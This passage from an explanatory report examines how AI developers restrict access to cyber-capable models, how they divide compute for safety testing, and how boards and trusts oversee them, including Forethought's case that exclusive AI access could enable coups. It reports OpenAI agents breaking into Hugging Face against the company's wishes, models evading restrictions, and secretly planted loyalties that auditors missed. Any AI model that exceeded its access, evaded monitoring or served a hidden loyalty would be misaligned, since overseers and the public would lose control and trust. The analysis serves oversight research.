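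These tiers restrict what people can do with a model more than which model they can use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. On one test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable scored 74.6%, a gap Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. An ordinary customer may lose very little by using Fable unless their work involves cybersecurity or biology.

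### Astra's restricted functions

OpenAI took this approach with Astra from the beginning. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that links a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it used flaws in a browser to build an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file.

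The public version of OpenAI's Astra model helps review and repair code but refuses requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that a flaw is dangerous), according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI gave the full functions to a small group of "alpha testers" it had chosen. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that they were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. The group included the US government and companies from OpenAI's existing access programme for cybersecurity, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The testers could use Astra to prove that a flaw was dangerous, which helps a security team with thousands of reported flaws decide what to repair first.

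OpenAI said it would extend these functions to Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme. As of November, OpenAI's guide to Daybreak still reserved them for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, which, with a few exceptions, is open only to approved organisations. The company judges applicants on identity, risk, intended use and their ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A small water company might struggle to meet the last criterion because it protects only its own customers. The guide also warns that buying OpenAI's products doesn't guarantee approval, though Forlini reported that the company regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue.

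Both companies restricted access at their own discretion, but OpenAI had a written threshold that called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic says in its system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not come from its equivalent policy. That may reflect well on Anthropic, which did more than it had promised, but it also means the policy wouldn't have stopped the company from releasing the model.

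Many organisations will get these functions only through a supplier. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) lists partners that may build OpenAI's cyber models into products and services they sell, while access to the models stays with the partner. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are on this list and were also Glasswing launch partners. The list also includes Accenture, which was not a Glasswing launch partner but has agreed to evaluate Anthropic's safety. Accenture therefore has commercial ties to both Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI.

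### Who is protected, and who profits?

The security argument for restricting access is that defenders need time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. An attacker needs only one flaw to get into a hospital's systems, while the hospital's suppliers have to find and repair all of them. If both sides get a much better tool on the same day, the attackers may win for a while. Zvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that giving the model to anyone with a credit card would have caused chaos, because it could find unknown flaws in almost all software. In June, Anthropic said that to its knowledge no developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. It expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, so a restricted release would at least give defenders those months to make repairs.

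The months of early access help most if the right defenders have the model, and most did not. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By then it had offered Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, at best one for every thousand that would probably need such tools. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

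Hugging Face had already run into this problem in July, when OpenAI's agents were attacking it. It asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused because the requests looked dangerous. Forlini reported that Hugging Face said this forced it to use an open-source Chinese model instead. An attacker with a similar open model would not have faced that delay.

Developers have tried to protect more people without letting them use the models directly. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is much lower if a user receives only a finished result, such as a repair for a flaw, and can't ask the model for an attack. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to a programme that gives priority to water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks and other defenders with few resources, according to TechRepublic's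 *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*. These measures should leave fewer organisations unprotected, but they also increase dependence on the developers and their chosen suppliers.

The objection about commercial advantage is harder to test. Axios argued that developers had become cybersecurity's "kingmakers", because they decide which firms get the best tools and make money from that decision. A security company with early access could find flaws that its competitors miss, and use that record to win over their customers. In June it was too early to know whether this would happen. Comparing the sales and published discoveries of firms with and without access, before and after April, would give some idea, but would require the names that the developers have withheld.

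Developers also have financial reasons not to restrict a model for long. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), pointed out that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months of broad availability, before competitors catch up. He also doubted that anyone would build $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies that the US government allowed. These incentives make it less likely that developers exaggerate danger just to keep a model exclusive. But developers can charge more while access is limited. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $8 and $40 for the more capable Mythos 5.2.

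The security case is strong enough to justify restricting dangerous functions for some time, but it doesn't justify letting the developer alone decide who gets them, particularly as some writers fear that exclusive access to even stronger models could help a small group seize power. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for work like Glasswing. In October, it was still deciding on applications itself, and the US government was involved only at the highest tier. Government involvement doesn't by itself make the process fair. Anthropic complained that the June order gave no specific details of the security concern and did not follow a transparent process.

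### Dividing compute inside a company

Employees with access to a new model may still lack the computing power to test it properly. A company has a limited number of chips, which its managers divide among training new models, serving customers, and research, including safety research. Serving customers brings in revenue, and training may lead to the next product. Safety tests are easy to cut when chips are short because their only result may be a reason to delay that product.

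A safety team that can run only a few tests will miss rare failures. Suppose that a model tries to get around its restrictions in one of every 1,000 long tasks. If the team can afford 100 test runs, its chance of seeing this at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.095, or about 9.5%.

If a model fails once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 3,000 runs has about a 95% chance of catching the failure at least once. A much smaller test will usually find nothing, and the people running it won't know whether the model is safe or they were unlucky. The failure may still occur many times a day when millions of people use the model.

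Companies run much larger tests than this. OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor rests partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own work, in which Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. A safety team that doubted the result would need enough compute to repeat much of the simulation. Checking whether a new training method had caused the improvement could take far more compute, because the team might have to train a second model without that method.

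In July 2023, OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It publicly pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024 and claimed that OpenAI had not kept the pledge. That August, Altman reaffirmed a commitment to spend at least 20% of the company's computing resources on safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

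The first version of the pledge promised compute to one research team and based the amount on what OpenAI had secured in 2023. The second covered safety in general. If a company had 100 units of compute in 2023 and has 1,000 today, 20% of the 2023 total is 20 units, only 2% of what it has now, while 20% of today's total is 200 units. But the company could use those 200 units for filters that stop customers from misusing its products, and leave its researchers with fewer than the original 20. So OpenAI could have kept the second promise while Leike was right about the first.

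Newer statements have the same problem. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitoring Astra for misbehaviour had a "significant compute cost", but gave no figure. Such monitoring protects users, and OpenAI deserves credit for devoting compute to it, but it doesn't give the safety team any more compute to test the company's claims. A more useful disclosure would state what share of the company's total compute goes to each of research, testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

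Willingness to delay training is another measure of how seriously a company takes safety, alongside the share of compute. OpenAI held back its large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. So safety concerns can stop even the biggest users of compute, at least after a serious incident and when the company's leaders agree.

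### Credits and access for outside researchers

Researchers outside the company usually have to pay for compute or ask for credits, which are prepaid use of a developer's models. Some credit programmes are large, but they don't necessarily support oversight of the developer. Anthropic's $35 million fund from August 2026, for example, supports people who secure open-source software, which is valuable but has little to do with checking Anthropic's own claims. Credits also work only with the models of the company that gives them, so a recipient who falls out with the company can lose both the funding and access to the models they were studying.

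Developers' general rules have made critical research risky. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers. Their terms of service prohibited much research on safety, and companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws. The main difficulty was often the testing itself rather than publishing criticism. To show that a model's safeguards fail, a researcher has to get past them, which can look exactly like misuse to the company. Some companies may have improved their rules since the brief came out in February 2025.

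Anthropic's verification programme solves part of this problem by letting approved people do security work that the safeguards would otherwise block. Criticising Anthropic is not among the activities forbidden at every tier, which include extortion and election interference. But the company can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A researcher who lost access after publishing a paper that embarrassed Anthropic would have trouble proving that the paper was the reason.

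Independent researchers are also limited to the lowest tier, which doesn't cover developing exploits. To test whether Anthropic has exaggerated or understated how well Mythos attacks other systems, they would have to join an organisation that qualifies for a higher tier.

The Stanford researchers propose a safe harbour, a promise by developers to protect people who test their models in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one in March 2024. Researchers who find flaws in traditional software already have such protections, as well as established rules for reporting what they find. A safe harbour would make it harder for a developer to punish a critic by closing an account, but it would not oblige the developer to provide credits or an unreleased model. Researchers without money would still depend on the company they wanted to study.

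## Could exclusive access free a few people from every check?

An AI developer's leaders depend on engineers to build models, security staff to guard them and managers to carry out decisions, and any of these people can refuse an order or report it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. A few people with sole use of the best models might then be able to take over a country, even a stable democracy.

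Forethought is a non-profit that studies how society could handle very advanced AI. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while working at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), though the paper doesn't represent the funder's views.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the fact that even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Large projects also need many workers. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million people.

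The next premise is that AI could do these people's jobs. Forethought means AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. AI in 2025 was far from this. Forethought estimates that one developer might run 1 to 10 billion copies of such AI by 2030 if it used computation as efficiently as the human brain. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate is very uncertain, but a workforce a thousand times smaller would still be bigger than Amazon's.

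The last premise is that these AI workers could obey whoever directs them. Employees may refuse an order because of their conscience, their reputation or a fear of prison, but an AI system's behaviour depends largely on its training, which the developer's leaders can influence. Forethought doesn't assume that AI will obey blindly, and it expects many people to demand systems that follow the law. It fears that leaders will prevail anyway by appealing to their legitimate authority, to productivity or to an emergency.

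If all of this holds, whoever directs the AI workers needs hardly anyone else, and other people's refusal no longer stops them. Some invented numbers show how much the check depends on headcount. Suppose that a chief executive gives an improper order, and that everyone who learns of it has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If the order takes 100 people to carry out, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

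1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.867, or about 87%.

If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, the chance is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096, or about 10%.

The five are just as honest as the hundred. In practice the executive would choose the five, so the real chance could be even lower. The same arithmetic applies to abuses much smaller than a coup, such as hiding a bad safety result from the board.

### Three risk factors

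Forethought identifies three ways AI could make it easier to seize power, one of which is an AI workforce openly loyal to an institution's leaders. In one of its scenarios, a developer builds AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well, but managers successfully argue that this would hurt productivity. No one in the scenario is planning to seize power, but the company loses the people who might have objected later.

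Another is hidden loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes this as someone deliberately causing a model to advance a particular actor's interests without telling its users or auditors. The actor could be an executive, a company or a government. Forethought worries most about executives, because a developer's AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and could pass a hidden loyalty to them. If governments and armies later adopted those successors, they would be relying on systems that served someone else.

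The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. If everyone had equally good AI, rival groups could keep each other in check. But developers have good reasons to withhold dangerous capabilities from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and doing so can widen the gap between those who have access and those who don't.

These factors reinforce one another. An executive with sole use of the best research model could use it to make its successors loyal to the executive in ways that auditors with weaker models would miss. This would be easier with openly obedient AI workers, who could do the work without involving human colleagues.

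### Between companies and within one

Forethought expects access to become concentrated both in a few companies and in a few people inside a company. Rising costs will leave fewer companies able to compete, and the first to automate AI research may pull far ahead of the rest. Governments may also merge projects for security reasons. When Forethought published its paper in April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test.

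Many researchers inside a company now use the best models because their work requires it. If AI takes over that work, they will no longer need access. Executives might also demand unrestricted, unmonitored use for themselves, and could direct more of the company's compute to their own projects. Access already varies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research's paper on models in internal use, treats privileged access as a defining feature of such use and describes access ranging from the whole company to selected teams or executives.

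Suppose one country has five equally good developers, but only three people at each can use its best model. The companies can check each other, but few employees could notice misuse. Another country has a single developer, where 2,000 employees share the best model. It has no rival to check it, but many of its employees could notice misuse. The first country looks safer if we count companies, but not if we count users. More competition would help the second country but do little about secrecy inside the first country's companies.

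### How far has this gone?

AI does a growing share of AI developers' work, according to their own figures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI announced that month that it had built an automated "research intern", but Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

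The share of work that AI does may rise quickly. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. But that share is a poor measure of how many human checks remain. AI could write most of a company's code while people still reviewed every important change. It could also do only a small part of the work but replace the few people who review how the company trains its models.

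AI models' obedience is less advanced. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI did not want them to. An executive who planned to rely on AI instead of people would have to worry about similar surprises. Their unreliability is poor protection, though, because developers are working hard to reduce it.

Rival developers' released models remain close in capability. On 7 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model was five points ahead. Such rankings leave out unreleased models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. A lead of a few weeks matters little when progress is slow, but it could matter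 a lot if AI research speeds up sharply.

Developers still need the consent of powerful outsiders. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* attributes over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and about 90% of advanced chip production to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Most developers therefore need someone else's data centres. Google is an exception because it develops models and owns much of the hardware. Governments can also intervene, as the US government did with its June order to Anthropic.

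Governments and armies still consist of people who can refuse orders, but Forethought is worried about how they use AI. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that checks on military, intelligence and police powers are already weak, and that companies can't easily police government use because contracts often forbid them to keep the data.

The full argument describes a possible future, and nobody in late 2026 could run a country with only AI and a few allies. A smaller version of the problem is much closer. A few people at a developer could misuse an unreleased model, or hide what it can do, with fewer colleagues around to notice.

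### Objections and replies

80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power one of the world's most pressing problems, but it also collects arguments against its own view. Power may stay spread out. AI may never become that persuasive or that good at research, and laws may adapt. People who have power now will fight to keep it, and anyone planning to seize more may not trust AI enough to try. 80,000 Hours accepts that extreme concentration is far from certain but replies that the probability is still high enough to be very concerning. Evidence from 2026 supports the objection that power may stay spread out among companies, because no developer has pulled far ahead of the others. There is much less evidence about concentration inside a company, which outsiders can hardly observe.

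A stronger objection is that wide access is dangerous. If anyone could use a model that was good at designing weapons, terrorists could too. A developer with no competitors might also feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. Forethought agrees that the public shouldn't have the most dangerous capabilities, but wants several independent bodies to have them, such as auditors, government institutes and representatives of the legislature. A plotter would then face well-equipped opponents, and the number of people who could leak or misuse the model would stay fairly small. Almost everyone could have less dangerous capabilities, such as political strategy. This seems right in principle, although each extra holder of a dangerous model gives thieves another target.

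80,000 Hours adds that developers could compete more recklessly if each is trying to become the only one. A world with one careful developer might be safer in some ways than a world with five hurried ones, but the transition to it could be the most dangerous stage.

Countermeasures can also backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to do it before someone else does. Stronger government control over developers might stop a company executive from seizing power but help a president do so. 80,000 Hours suggests using less adversarial language and focusing on measures that would be hard to exploit in a power grab, such as transparency and audits. It also advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly. The risk of empowering a government leader seems the most serious. Forethought proposes giving information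 and access to legislators from all major parties as well as to officials, so that no single branch of government controls the developers.

The argument also lacks direct evidence. It relies on scenarios, and we can't learn from history how coups would work without soldiers. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer safeguards that would be worth having even if nobody ever attempted a coup. For example, reviewing how executives use an unreleased model would help to catch theft, fraud and concealed test results.

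### Rules for models used inside a company

Forethought recommends that developers publish rules on what their models may do and train the models to follow them. Anthropic has such rules in its constitution for Claude, a document about the model's character and values. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately: "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." Anthropic also writes in the constitution that Claude shouldn't pursue hidden agendas or favour the company's interests when deciding how to help users.

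OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec* (2025), which includes what the company calls red-line principles. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that, under these principles, OpenAI will never use system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity in OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. This protects customers, but the risk here comes from models that customers never see. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argued that good public rules would offer little reassurance if a stronger internal model worked under different ones. Anthropic had a similar gap in July 2026. Its immediate goal was to check training against the constitution only for its main models, and it planned to extend the checks later to internal models in high-stakes use.

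A company that writes its model's rules can also change them. Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that Anthropic doesn't say who must approve changes, though he thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend. An essay in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, objects to calling the document a constitution, because a real constitution limits the power of rulers and this one isn't meant to. The rules also do little if executives can use a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Forethought says that developers' employees already have access to such versions, which have legitimate research uses.

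### Logs and approvals

Logs could show who used a model and for what, if someone reads them. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This is the most relevant commitment any developer has made on the subject, but it is still a goal, and Anthropic doesn't say that anyone outside management will be able to read the records. If the chief executive's subordinates decide which alerts to pursue, they may hesitate over one about their boss. A board member or outside evaluator with direct access to the logs would have less to fear from pursuing it.

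Requiring several people to approve sensitive work would stop some abuses before they happened. Forethought proposes this, with more signatures for projects that use a lot of compute, since these could do the most damage. It wants these controls to apply to senior executives too. Getting approval would slow work down, and a second signature adds little protection if the same boss appointed both signatories.

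Developers have adopted only parts of this. OpenAI evaluates a model's alignment before internal use, but this doesn't restrict what a particular executive may later do with the model. At Anthropic, one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could allow temporary internal use before an alignment audit was complete. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the officer "can (and usually will)" do so, as long as the company finished the audit and sought another approval within a reasonable time. Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to internal use, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds it unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

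### Audits and shared access

An audit for hidden loyalties looks for signs that a model favours someone it shouldn't. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's inner workings, its training data and the code used to train it, because a well-hidden loyalty might not show up in conversation. In experiments, auditors who could only question a model have failed to find loyalties that researchers had planted. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends testing whether models favour particular people or organisations, and strictly controlling who can alter training, with the controls applying to executives too.

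Anthropic has tried some related measures. It checked a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. A later repeat found nothing either. The check was part of a wider goal that included a promise to audit certain powerful internal models within a reasonable time of their first use. Anthropic retired that goal in October 2026, while it reconsiders which alignment goals work best.

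Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This could reveal that someone had secretly swapped or altered a model after training. It wouldn't reveal a loyalty trained into the approved weights, so it can't replace an audit.

The most ambitious proposal is to give overseers the same capabilities as the people they oversee. Forethought suggests that boards, many employees, auditors and several parts of government should have the same access as a developer's executives. Where this is too dangerous, they should at least be able to monitor how the executives use the model. Equal access would have to include compute, because an auditor who can run ten copies of a model could not keep up with an executive who can run a million.

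No developer has gone this far. Anthropic gives the unredacted version of its safety roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps choose the board. This tells them about the company's plans but gives them no extra capabilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave other organisations access to a powerful model, but for cyber defence rather than to check on Anthropic. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI come closer.

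Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that they would still help, because many people who would seize power if it were easy would never try if they had to overcome several obstacles. Removing a safeguard can also alert others, particularly if it was easy to keep and the leader has no good excuse. But this works only if someone else notices and has the authority to object. A promise in a contract with a government or another company is therefore more useful than an internal policy, which the leaders may be able to change on their own.

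## How independent is oversight inside the company?

OpenAI has made one such promise to a government, in a memorandum with California's attorney general about who could overrule its managers. In October 2025 it also turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic designed its own arrangements and described them to investors before its shares began trading in November 2026. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no trust or foundation above it.

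| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides on a release | The chief executive or someone he designates | Managers, with no clear duty to ask the board | Google's executives |
| Who else could stop it | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation | The board of directors | Alphabet's board |
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation | A trust and the seven co-founders | Alphabet's shareholders, with two founders holding most of the votes |

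### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

Before OpenAI releases a model, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The decision then falls to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates. Two bodies could overrule him, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns 26% of the business, can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Managers therefore can't take away the committee's power to halt a release by relaxing those thresholds.

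Halting a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. The committee might be able to stop a training run through its authority over safety procedures, but an explicit power to do so would be harder to dispute in an emergency.

The committee also depends on people with divided roles. Many of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board as well, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made exceptions for Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and for Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

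Under the California memorandum, Kolter may also attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information that its directors receive, so he doesn't have to rely on a summary written for his committee. But managers prepare most of what any board reads, and a director can't ask about a test result that nobody has mentioned. Aprill points out that outsiders can hardly judge how well this arrangement works, because the company doesn't have to publish much about it.

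### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A public benefit corporation may put the public interest ahead of profit, but nobody outside the company can make it do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason for creating the trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, but their main power is to choose directors.

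The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, as loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Anthropic's founders helped to choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, who runs a law programme on AI at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the system was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. In October 2026 they added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be enough for choosing directors, but it is a weakness if the trustees must judge whether managers' evidence about a model is convincing, because they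 would need someone else to tell them.

Outsiders knew little about the trust's terms until the company filed to go public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the trust was opaque and could block important decisions under undisclosed rules. Four days later, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, disclosed several of the terms and added new ones.

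The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Each founder still involved has one vote on how to use this share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

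Most accounts say that the trust fills four of the seven board seats. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects only three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, whose appointment or removal requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. Founders are likely to control that committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee under an exemption from stock exchange rules that would otherwise require the committee to be independent. The company qualifies for the exemption because the trust controls the board.

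If HeadTopics' summary is right, the difference would matter when the trustees wanted to stop the release of a model that the founders were determined to sell. The trustees couldn't forbid the release, because the S-1 gives them no authority over daily management and strategy, as Popular AI notes. They also couldn't dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, because their power works only through the directors, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They would have to persuade those directors to vote against the release, or replace them with people who would. Three votes out of seven aren't enough, so the outcome would depend on a director whom both the trustees and the founders' committee had accepted. The release might also go ahead before the board met. Frazier saw nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required managers to leave such a decision to the board.

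Empty board seats can also weaken the trust. In early October, loops found that the trust had filled only three of its four seats, after one director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders, so the trustees had gone months without a majority because they hadn't appointed anyone. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

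Anthropic can also change the trust. When the company announced it in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent. Before the S-1, loops read Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, found no such procedure, and presumed it was in the unpublished trust agreement. On thezvi's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of shares, which lets them vote on limited matters. Persuading all these people would be much harder than rewriting an internal policy, but the trust is meant to check their work.

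The trust has some advance warning of important decisions. Under the pre-listing rules, Anthropic had to notify it before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan, and loops infers that it appointed Liddell too. These two are probably the best placed to question managers about a model, if they have the staff and the time.

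Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the sale of shares to public investors to put growing pressure on the structure. The special shares protect managers from investors who want quicker profits, but they don't protect the trust if the founders want quicker profits too.

### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and answers to Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to the board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through special shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks. The company has internal councils that review safety, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether any of them could halt a deployment on its own.

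Google is not necessarily more likely to release a dangerous model. Alphabet earns most of its money from other products and has a reputation to lose, so its executives may sometimes be more cautious than those of a younger company. But if they decided to take a risk, nobody inside the company would clearly have both the job of objecting and the power to change the decision.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

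On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board controlled the company through a non-profit and had the legal authority to dismiss him. Most of its members held no shares in the business. Four days later, Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

The employees defeated the board, with help from investors. Victor and Efrati report in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* that three senior researchers told associates that first night that they had resigned. They included Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and Aleksander Madry, who led the team assessing potential risks from AI. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the board resigned. The directors could have kept their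 seats, but they would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so it would be wrong to describe the episode as investors overturning a safety decision. The revolt may even have been a healthy response to directors who barely explained a huge decision, and few employees will defend a check they don't understand.

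The directors also seem to have been short of information. Helen Toner, one of those who left, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI's new chair objected to her reopening the dispute and cited the review. If her account is right, the board had complete authority over the company but did not hear about the launch of its most important product until after it had happened.

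The foundation's power to replace directors would be just as hard to use today. If the foundation removed the company's leaders and most of the staff quit, it would face the same choice as the board did in 2023. The safety committee's power is more promising because it is narrower. Employees are much less likely to resign over a month's delay to a model than over the dismissal of a popular chief executive.

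### Anthropic's pledge to pause

At OpenAI, those being overseen outlasted a check on them. Anthropic weakened a check on itself in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The policy is the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

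The new condition makes a pause much less likely. Anthropic itself judges whether its five-point lead on one index at the end of September counts as significant. In a close race, the company might never have to pause.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for the change. If one developer stops while its competitors continue, the most capable models may come from companies that care less about safety, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic has since applied the same reasoning to a slowdown. According to thezvi, the S-1 indicates that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warns investors in the S-1 that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Anthropic may therefore still make decisions that hurt its business, but it has given up a commitment that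 would have forced it to make one.

The way Anthropic changed its policy shows how little protection the old one offered, even if the new one is better. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. Nobody outside the company had to agree. A pledge to pause is most useful when pausing has become expensive, which is also when the people who made it have the strongest reason to reconsider. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, similarly said that the real test of Anthropic's public purpose would come when it was costly.

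Companies need to be able to correct their policies, because a rule from 2023 may require a test that no longer measures anything useful. Anthropic could let managers update its tests but require the trust's consent, or a delay of several months, before they weaken a commitment to stop. OpenAI's memorandum offers more protection here because California's attorney general is a party to it.

### Employees who speak up

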